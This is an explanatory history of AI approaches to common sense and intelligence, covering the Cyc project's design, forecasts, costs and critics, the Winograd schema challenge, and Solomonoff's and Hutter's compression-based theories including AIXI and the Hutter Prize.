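Lenat and his colleagues thought a broad knowledge base would also make new knowledge easier to add, because people usually learn a new thing as a variation on something they already know. Someone adding an entry for Britannia metal, for example, could copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differs between the two alloys.

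The obvious alternative was to let a program learn by reading. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why he had rejected this in the early 1980s. To understand "The box is in the pen", a reader has to know that a box fits inside an animal pen but not inside a writing pen. A program therefore needs common sense before it can read, so it can't get its common sense from reading. Lenat thought machine learning had the same difficulty, since people learn at the edge of what they already know. The only way out he could see was to "prime the pump" by hand, in three stages:

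1. People write down common-sense knowledge until Cyc has enough to understand ordinary text.
2. Cyc learns by reading and by talking to people, and needs less and less help.
3. When it has learned what people already know, it makes discoveries through its own experiments.

Writing knowledge by hand was meant to be temporary, because the plan depended on Cyc being able to teach itself once it knew enough. In 1991 Lenat and Feigenbaum came close to claiming that knowledge is sufficient for intelligence. They proposed that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered control mechanism, and so machines lack knowledge instead.

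### What a reader has to know about Napoleon and Wellington

McCarthy drew the team's attention to a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers assume that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, though the text states neither. Lenat and colleagues worked out some of the general knowledge behind these two conclusions:

- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and some part of it interests them.
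- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear about it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.
- A person lives for a single continuous period.

This shows that Wellington must have heard the news, but not why readers find that unsurprising. If Napoleon's barber had died on St Helena, nobody would expect Wellington to know. Cyc also needs the information that news of famous people spreads widely and is especially likely to reach their allies and enemies, that Wellington and Napoleon were bitter enemies, and that European countries had long been in regular contact. To explain why news spreads at all, the team wrote a hierarchy of human motives. Listeners are curious, and people who bring important news gain importance themselves.

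Even these facts don't explain why Wellington was sad, since people are often pleased when an enemy dies. Explaining two short sentences had already required facts about geography, communications and human psychology. But Lenat and his colleagues found that such chains of explanation soon ended in basic facts about motives, economics and everyday physics, which many other texts also depend on. In 1985 each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles, which would make the task very large but finite.

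### From frames to higher-order logic

At first Cyc stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots. The frame for coke, the fuel, had a slot for colour with the value "gray" and a slot for hardness with the value "high". Ambiguous statements were harder to record. When an article mentioned that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, the team found six possible meanings, including small compared with other water birds' wings and small in relation to the grebe's own body. They gave each meaning its own kind of slot.

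A slot in a frame links one thing to one value, which works for "coke is gray" but not for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". Frames were also a clumsy way to express beliefs about other people's wishes and statements about other statements. By the late 1980s the team had moved to a language based on first-order logic, with higher-order extensions that allow general statements about properties and relations as well as about individual things. Cyc's language, CycL, also allows statements about other statements and about what the inference engine is doing.

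Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give an example of how Cyc reasons. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc can use six rules:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
5. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
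6. People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc finds the answer by resolution, starting by assuming that the person is not smiling. But most of these rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

Cyc originally gave each rule a numerical certainty factor, as MYCIN did. This became unmanageable when dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Builders of expert systems sometimes adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Lenat replaced most of the numbers with a default assumption that each assertion is true, and Cyc now compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. This avoids false precision, but errors still accumulate in long arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, all of them are right only 37 per cent of the time. Lenat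 and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong.

### Contexts that keep contradictions apart

One of Cyc's assertions is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is wrong in total darkness and during heart surgery. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a large knowledge base can't simply hold both "you can see people's noses" and "you cannot see anything".

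Cyc solves this by placing every assertion in at least one context, also called a microtheory, with its own assumptions. The assertion about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light. Vampires can exist in a context for a work of fiction without affecting Cyc's conclusions about real people. To use an assertion from another context, Cyc must also import any assumptions that the two contexts don't share. Software also warns people when an assertion they enter seems to contradict an existing one, so that they can work out where each holds.

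This is one of Cyc's best ideas, because much of what people know holds only in certain times, places or stories. It also slowed the work. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and researchers who used it reported that even a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one.

### Over 1,000 special-purpose reasoners

An expressive language makes reasoning slow. The team first looked for a fast general method of reasoning in higher-order logic, which Lenat and Marcus call a trap, because such a method probably doesn't exist. Cyc instead separates its knowledge from its reasoning methods, as McCarthy and Hayes had proposed in 1969. It keeps each assertion in CycL but can also store copies in other formats, each suited to a special-purpose reasoner. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

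One of Cyc's special reasoners handles relations such as being located inside something. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to work through a long chain of places, from Austin to Texas and outwards. The special reasoner computes all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc faces a problem, it uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

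Cyc used its general theorem prover only as a last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. In about 2013 the team quietly turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

This result counts against the hope that a program could combine written facts with one general way of reasoning. When Cyc was too slow in a new field, its engineers asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. This was practical, but it meant that people were again writing heuristics for each subject, which Lenat had once hoped EURISKO would do.

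### Forecasts and what happened

Lenat's forecasts are unusually easy to check because many of them had dates and numbers.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team will encode a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, and most of the common sense behind it, in about ten years | The team turned away from encoding articles to concentrate on what they leave unsaid. By 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions |
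| 1989–1991 | By 1994 or 1995 Cyc will know enough to learn more easily by reading than from engineers. By about 2000 nobody will want a computer without it | Engineers were still entering knowledge by hand in 1995, and computers did not come with Cyc |
| 1995 | Cyc is approaching the point where it can support reading and machine learning, and hopes for the next ten years are "very high" | In a 2006 test, people judged only about half of the statements that Cyc had gathered from text to be correct |
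| 2001 | With help from the public, Cyc will have 100 million assertions by 2007. By 2011 it will have learned all that humanity knows | Cyc had about 30 million assertions in the early 2020s. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, the free version, in 2017 |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done, and most of what remains is specialist knowledge | In 2023 people still checked every assertion by hand before it went in |

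The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc would need also grew. Lenat recalled that the original plan was to write a million axioms, enough for Cyc to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s. By 1991 he put the break-even point at about 10 million facts, and by 2001 he expected Cyc to match a typical person at 100 million. Cyc passed a million and then 10 million without the predicted results. It never reached 100 million, so that prediction remains untested, but the two earlier failures are a good reason to doubt it.

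Lenat also repeatedly announced that the transition was under way. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk from about 2006, he said that Cyc was complete enough to take over more and more of the work, and that most of the effort now went into machine learning and language understanding. The project had used about 1,000 person-years by then, and it used about another 1,000 over the next 17 years.

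### What an assertion cost

In *Cyc*, a long obituary for the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That works out to about $100,000 per person-year and just under $7 per rule. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, the project spent an average of 8 minutes on each rule. But around 1990 the team had estimated that one rule took 80 minutes, including the time to get the knowledge from someone and to test and correct the result. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times Liu's figure.

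Faster work in later years explains only part of this gap. The cost of an assertion seems to have fallen from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, perhaps because engineers were adding many simple facts for particular customers. But in 1995 Cyc already had about a million assertions after 100 person-years of work, an average of about 12 minutes each, far less than 80 minutes.

The better explanation is that most assertions are not rules of the kind that took 80 minutes. The assertion "Surgeons are doctors", for example, takes only moments to enter. Cyc knew about 1,000 occupations, and Lenat describes 1,000 simple statements about them and one general rule that unrelated occupations rarely overlap. The general rule replaces about a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons", and presumably took much more thought. If every difficult rule took 80 minutes, 2,000 person-years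 would have been enough for at most 3 million of them.

This makes it hard to accept Lenat and Marcus's claim that nearly all of Cyc's tens of millions of assertions are general rules of thumb, unless the 80-minute estimate was much too high. It also makes the number of assertions a poor measure of progress. Lenat called the exact number a red herring, because a good general rule can replace a huge number of specific ones. For instance, the team gave Cyc the biological classification of living things and a single rule that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, these replace about 100 million statements such as "no moose is a mouse."

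### What Cyc was used for

Cycorp earned enough from governments and companies to survive for decades. From 2007 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had a bacterial infection after a particular heart operation, and Cyc helped turn the request into a database search. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for financial firms that flagged a possible case of insider trading. The system found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and inferred that they knew each other. Cyc also supported a US government terrorism database, which closed in 2008.

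The best evidence that common sense helped in these projects comes from the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base. This suggests that much of the knowledge was reusable. It doesn't show that Cyc gave the clinic better answers than an ordinary medical database with a good search program would have, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

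Most of these uses are close to what expert systems did in the 1980s. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, the speaker from Cycorp called it the last large expert-system company still in business. Staying in business is an achievement, but a different one from building a machine that teaches itself.

### Outside assessments

Cycorp never published results for Cyc on the public benchmarks that other AI researchers used, so outsiders found it very hard to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who favour symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that there was no systematic published evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Davis thought this harsh, but reported that even specialists in knowledge representation often held a similar opinion.

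Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who knew Lenat for about forty years, offered several times to connect Cyc to his own question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access more than once but never provided it, and eventually admitted to worrying that Wolfram would find Cyc "bogus". Wolfram had suggested a test, which they never tried, using problems such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain. Wolfram|Alpha could do the arithmetic, but it needed common sense to work out that the marbles in the drain were gone.

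Secrecy probably also limited Cyc's influence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Cycorp "lukewarm" and suggests this may be because the system is closed. The free version contained only part of Cyc, and Cycorp said it withdrew that version because people were confusing it with the full system.

### The defence

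A few weeks before he died, Lenat answered his critics in a paper with Marcus. They argue that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. When they asked ChatGPT whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, it replied that there was no way to know, although it had just told them that he kills himself at the end. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of every fact and rule in it, so a person can check the answer. Marcus had been more guarded in 2016, when he told MIT Technology Review that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy but was a serious attempt to deal with the subtlety of everyday reasoning.

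They propose combining the two approaches. People should be suspicious when a language model predicts something that no logical argument supports, or when a logical system concludes something that almost never appears in human writing. Language models might also translate English into CycL, so that Cyc could finally learn by reading.

The point about checking answers is good and still applies to much better models than the ChatGPT of 2023. Lean plays a similar role in mathematics, but everyday assertions have exceptions, so even a complete record of Cyc's reasoning does not guarantee its conclusion as a Lean proof does. The proposal was also a large concession by Lenat, who had argued in 1984 that a program could not understand English until people had given it common sense by hand. Nearly forty years later, he hoped to get that understanding from programs that had learned it from text.

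### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that doesn't depend on what is inside the machine. He developed it with Davis and Leora Morgenstern and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used an example of this kind in 1972. Lenat gives a version of Winograd's example:

- The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.
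- The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. "They" refers to the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so it doesn't show which group is meant. Questions about what the pronoun refers to should be easy for people, and the designers tried to exclude any that a program could answer by counting which words tend to occur together. Levesque thought a program would need something like knowledge and reasoning to do well.

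At a competition in 2016, the best program answered 58 per cent of the qualifying questions correctly, and no entrant reached the second round. Language models then improved quickly on the standard set of 273 questions. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71 per cent in 2019. Later that year, another model scored 90 per cent after training on about 40,000 similar questions. GPT-3 scored 88 per cent in 2020 without such training. People score about 92 to 96 per cent.

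Researchers usually replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. In the example, "the police feared violence" should get a higher probability than "the demonstrators feared violence". In 1995 Lenat had written that statistics and word frequencies "do not resolve such questions". This was true of the statistical methods of the time, which mostly counted words that occurred near each other, but it was wrong as a claim about what a program could ever learn from text.

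Lenat still saw the test as an opportunity for Cyc. In 2019 he suggested to Wolfram that they work together on "knocking the Winograd sentence pairs out of the park". Nothing came of the suggestion, and language models excelled at the test instead.

Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote a 2022 paper that declared the challenge defeated but denied that the winning programs had common sense. They had good reasons for caution. GPT-3's developers found 132 of the test's schemas in its training data, though in a different format. In 2021 another group required models to get both sentences in a pair right and controlled for clues in the wording. Without special training, several well-known models then did no better than chance. Both problems matter less for current models, which can usually answer newly written pairs and explain their answers.

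Lenat was right that a general intelligence would need common sense, but wrong about how a machine could get it. He described a real circular problem, that reading requires common sense and common sense comes from reading, but a neural network can improve at both together, a little at a time. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate a great many of the statements in Cyc.

### Everyday reasoning in current models

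Newer tests have had to use less ordinary situations. SimpleBench, from 2024, contains about 200 multiple-choice questions that need little specialist knowledge but often include misleading details. In one, someone puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question includes enough numbers to make a calculation seem necessary. The right answer is that no whole cubes remain, because they melt. A small group of people averaged 84 per cent. The best model scored 42 per cent in 2024, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76 per cent in November 2025.

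Some common-sense mistakes were still easy to elicit from chatbots in early 2026. When users asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car, several leading models recommended walking because it was so close, although the car has to be there too. The question closely resembles McCarthy's airport problem of 1958. The models did not lack relevant facts. If asked directly, a model can say that a car wash cleans cars that people bring to it, but the models that recommended walking failed to use this fact.

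Brachman and Levesque argue in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that this difference is the central problem. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge from experience effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals, and they argue that collecting facts, however many, won't produce this ability. They compare systems like Cyc to calculators. A person enters some facts and a question, and the system returns a conclusion that doesn't affect what it does next. People mostly follow routines, but when something unexpected happens, they use common sense to decide what is going on and what to do.

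This is a fair criticism of Cyc, which mostly just responded to questions. It explains the project's failure less well, because Cyc also failed at things that don't require goals of its own, such as learning from text. Cyc may also have had too few facts, or the wrong ones, but this is hard to tell without public tests. Brachman and Levesque also wrote that arguably no AI system with a serious amount of general common sense had ever emerged. That claim is now out of date, because current models can answer most everyday questions, and as agents they use everyday knowledge to complete long tasks and deal with unexpected results.

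But the success of language models doesn't show that facts are enough, because the text they learn from also contains stories, arguments, instructions and conversations, which record how people use what they know. Cyc's engineers left out most of this when they wrote knowledge down as separate assertions, and then had to write more than 1,000 reasoners to restore some of it.

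## Compression as a theory of intelligence: Solomonoff and Hutter

Lenat had people write Cyc's knowledge by hand because he thought a program needs common sense before it can read. Another line of work avoids this step by treating compression as the key problem. Lossless compression means encoding data in fewer bits so that a program can restore the original exactly, and it is the same task as predicting the data well. A program that predicts its data well must pick up whatever knowledge the predictions depend on, so nobody has to write that knowledge down.

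### Why a better predictor writes a shorter file

If a predictor gives a symbol probability p just before the symbol appears, the symbol costs about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to store. A symbol with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. Suppose two predictors have to compress the sequence ABABABAB, and only one of them expects the letters to alternate:

| | Expects no pattern | Expects alternation |
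|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each letter | 1/2 | 1/2 for the first, then 7/8 |
| Cost of 8 letters | 8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Cost of 1,000 letters | 1,000 bits | 193 bits |
| Cost of a letter that breaks the pattern | 1 bit | 3 bits |

Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible letters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share of the letter that comes next, divides that share in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the text. The file is a short binary fraction inside the final interval. After eight letters, the better predictor's interval is 0.196 wide and the other's is 1/256 wide, so the other predictor's fraction needs more digits. The decompressor runs the same predictor and makes the same divisions to recover the letters from the fraction.

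A compressor can also serve as a predictor, because its code lengths imply probabilities. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves the equivalence in both directions, up to an additive constant, for models that predict one symbol at a time. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that developers already train language models to compress, because training minimises the sum of −log p over the training text.

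The decompressor also needs a copy of the predictor, so a fair measure of the compressed size includes the length of that program. Otherwise, a predictor that contained the whole text would compress it to nothing.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U is the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most data have no such short description, because there are far fewer short files than long ones. Under 1 per cent of all files of a given length can be compressed by even one byte.

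The choice of reference machine matters little here. Putting a translator in front of a program written for one machine lets it run on another, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator, whatever the data.

No program can compute K for every string. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) gives a short proof. If a program could compute K, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first with a K of at least 10,000 bits. That program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, but by definition no program that short can print the string. Better compressors can lower the estimate of K, but there is no general way to tell when the estimate equals K.

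### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, published a closely related idea in 1964. He wanted to predict a sequence without knowing in advance what kind of sequence it was. He treated every program whose output begins with the data so far as a possible explanation, and gave it a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The probability of the data is the sum of these weights:

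ξ(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

ξ(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x if a coin toss decides each bit of its program. The probability of a particular next symbol is ξ for the data with that symbol added, divided by ξ for the data alone.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10 because the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. If the program for this formula is 30 bits longer than the program for 2k, it gets about a billionth of the weight. If the next number is 58, that rules out 2k but not the longer formula.

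Solomonoff's method makes few errors on any computable sequence, meaning one that some program can produce. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a limit on them. If ξ<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the method gives to the correct symbol at step t, then

Σ (1 − ξ<sub>t</sub>)<sup>2</sup> ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(x) ≈ 0.35 K(x), summed over all steps t

If the shortest program for the sequence has 1,000 bits, the total squared error never exceeds 347, even over an infinite sequence. The method can therefore give the correct symbol a probability below one half fewer than 1,400 times.

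A similar limit applies to random sources if a program can compute their probabilities. The method's probabilities converge on the true ones. Its average loss is higher than that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities, but the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of predictions. Hutter concluded that, apart from the computing it would take, the problem of sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way".

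### AIXI

A prediction doesn't determine what to do. In 2000 Hutter added this part with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent in an unknown environment. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an input xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to a final cycle m. AIXI chooses its action as follows:

aₖ = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>xₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>xₘ</sub> (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

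The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. Each program q is a possible environment that would have produced all the inputs so far in response to the agent's actions, and would go on to produce the inputs xₖ to xₘ.
- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in that future.
- The alternating sums and maxima are a search through possible futures. Each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum assumes that the agent will choose its best action.
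- "arg max" selects the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose AIXI has one chance to press one of two buttons, and only two programs fit its experience. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives none. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button has an expected reward of 0.8 and AIXI presses it.

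AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under its prior. This is true by definition and doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to a series of $10 notes and hands each one over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one.

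Hutter also expected a stronger result, that no other program could learn significantly faster than AIXI. He measured speed in cycles of interaction and ignored computing time. By this standard, breaking a code is easy for AIXI even if it requires factoring an enormous number, because the method has a short description.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Other agents can still do better in the particular environment we care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI, unlike programs designed for driving, would start with no knowledge of roads.

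### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ), which the definition caps at 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

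AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this isn't independent evidence for AIXI, since they derived the measure from its equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent gets the maximum score exactly when it maximises expected reward under the chosen prior.

The measure also differs from the definition of AGI as the ability to do what people can do. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They suggested that some learning algorithms might not score far below them, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

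### The claims that compression is enough

Hutter argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and would solve the AI problem if it could run in a reasonable time. He wrote that he had reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions". He was claiming that the whole of AIXI, including its planning, would be enough. The *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* page for the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, whose prize Hutter funds, comes closer to claiming that compression alone is enough. It says a program should be smarter than a person if it compresses a large sample of Wikipedia better than a person could.

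Mahoney made the most direct argument for text. It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which:

1. Assume that the judge and the person share a language model P, which gives a probability P(s) to every string of text s.
2. An ideal compressor of human text has to know P, because the best code for s has a length of −log<sub>2</sub> P(s) bits.
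3. For any question q and answer a, a machine that knows P can calculate the probability of the answer as P(qa)/P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer.
4. If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, they have the same distribution as the person's, and the judge cannot tell the two apart.

Mahoney added that real people differ from one another, which helps the machine because the judge has to allow for some variation.

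The argument works for an ideal compressor, but little follows from it about one that is merely very good. Compression scores are averages over all the text, and some important errors add very few bits. For example, if understanding a proof saves 10 bits in a passage that compresses to 1,000, a program that can't follow proofs compresses the passage only 1 per cent worse. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general AI. They also pointed out that what a young child knows about the world is of little use for compressing an encyclopedia. Mahoney wrote that it was not known whether his benchmark would lead to AI, and that a good language model is different from a system that is useful for a particular purpose.

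Others wanted to make compression the centre of AGI research. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, wrote that Hutter had "mathematically solved the AGI problem (!)" and that the main task left was to make the compression tractable. Franz proposed starting with an algorithm that can compress all very simple sequences, then gradually extending it to more complex ones. This would avoid the usual pattern of AI research, in which a program does well on one complex task but fails to generalise. But Franz had only a tentative outline of such an algorithm.

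Wolff (2015) argued in *Information compression, intelligence, computing, and mathematics* that much of perception, thought and computing is compression by finding matching patterns and merging them. For example, when people look at a landscape, blink and look again, they see one landscape instead of two. Wolff's many examples show that intelligent systems compress information, but not that a system that compresses well will be intelligent.

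Interest in the theory continues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence" and extends it to agents with goals other than reward. The title of *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes an equally strong claim for universal induction, Solomonoff's part of the theory.

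### The ideal is uncomputable, and the computable version is too slow

Since no program can compute K or ξ exactly, nobody can build AIXI. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and this definition is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

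Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate. In each cycle, it runs all of these and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program it kept.

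AIXItl's time per cycle is proportional to t · 2<sup>l</sup>. This is the same combinatorial explosion as in chess, with programs in place of moves. A program of 100 bits is about as long as the word "intelligence" in a text file, but there are 2<sup>100</sup> programs of that length. If each took a microsecond, AIXItl would need about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years to choose one action.

Hutter conceded that the theory seemed to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level". He hoped that researchers could derive practical systems from it by restricting the environments. They did build an approximation that learned several small games, but Franz doubted that its method could go much further. Hutter also raised the more serious possibility that evolution had used its enormous computing power to discover things that now guide human reasoning, and stored them in our genes. In that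 case, it might be impossible to get from a simple formula to an efficient program.

These are objections to the route, and they count against the definition only if limited resources are part of what intelligence means. Pei Wang thinks they are, and defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter disagree, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This is a good reason not to score agents by efficiency, but limited resources are still most of the problem in building one.

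### The choice of reference machine

Some critics argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter replied that their measure does not weight all environments equally. This is correct, but it makes the measure depend on the weights, which in turn depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

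*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can behave badly under some choices of machine. For prediction, changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors, but AIXI has no such guarantee. Suppose the left button now gives a reward of 0.3 every time and the right button gives 1, but the agent's prior strongly favours a false environment where pressing the right button even once ends all reward forever. The agent keeps pressing the left button, and as long as it does, the false environment predicts exactly what happens, so the agent never sees evidence against it.

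Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They proved that one exists for any computable way of behaving, provided that the behaviour keeps earning some minimum reward. With such a prior, AIXI can predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. These results also affect the measure of intelligence:

- With one reference machine in the agent and another in the measure, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
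- For some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.
- Every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

Hutter helped to show that his own proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal established almost nothing. He and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

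These machines may be contrived, and a sensible one might behave differently, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter considered requiring short translators to and from some standard machine, but then the result depends on which machine is the standard. The requirement also might not exclude much. If the dogmatic agent needs an expected reward of only 0.001 to stay obedient, the translator in one direction takes about 10 bits, and the one in the other direction is also fairly short if the behaviour is simple.

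This objection does apply to the definition, because the measure is supposed to rank agents by intelligence, and using a different machine can reverse the order of two agents.

### Predicting and acting

A dogmatic agent still learns to predict the consequences of what it does, but it mistakenly never tries anything else. The weakness is in long-term action, because if the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of losing all later rewards has no effect, and AIXI predicts sequences well again.

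More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But exploration can be dangerous, and Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to have extremely bad results. Hutter had earlier described a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, before it can learn to recharge. He thought such a robot would need some built-in abilities.

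Legg and Hutter criticised tests of pure prediction for a similar reason, writing that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Their definition avoids this objection because it scores actions. The objection does apply to the claim that compression alone is enough, since compression supplies only the last sum in AIXI's formula, and the rewards and planning must come from elsewhere. Mahoney's argument partly answers the objection, because in a conversation a machine can act by giving the answer it predicts a person would give. But its goals then come from the people who wrote the text, and the text is much less useful for choosing actions that nobody has tried or described.

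## Compression put to the test: the Hutter Prize and language models

Since 2006 Hutter has paid people to compress text better, hoping this will lead to AGI. Training language models to predict text later tested the same idea on a much larger scale.

### The contest and its records

Contestants for the Hutter Prize write a program that compresses a fixed sample of Wikipedia and restores it exactly. The sample was originally enwik8, a file of 100 million bytes. In 2020 Hutter replaced it with enwik9, which has a billion bytes, and raised the prize fund from €50,000 to €500,000. An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the programs that compress and restore the sample. An entry has to beat the record by at least 1 per cent, and the winner receives a percentage of the fund equal to the percentage improvement. The programs have to run in about 50 hours on one processor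 core, with less than 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor.

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists these records:

| File | Date | Program | Author | Total size in bytes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | March 2006 | paq8f | Matt Mahoney | 18,324,887 | starting point |
| enwik8 | September 2006 | paq8hp5 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 17,073,018 | 6.8% |
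| enwik8 | May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 16,481,655 | 3.5% |
| enwik8 | May 2009 | decomp8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,949,688 | 3.2% |
| enwik8 | November 2017 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,284,944 | 4.2% |
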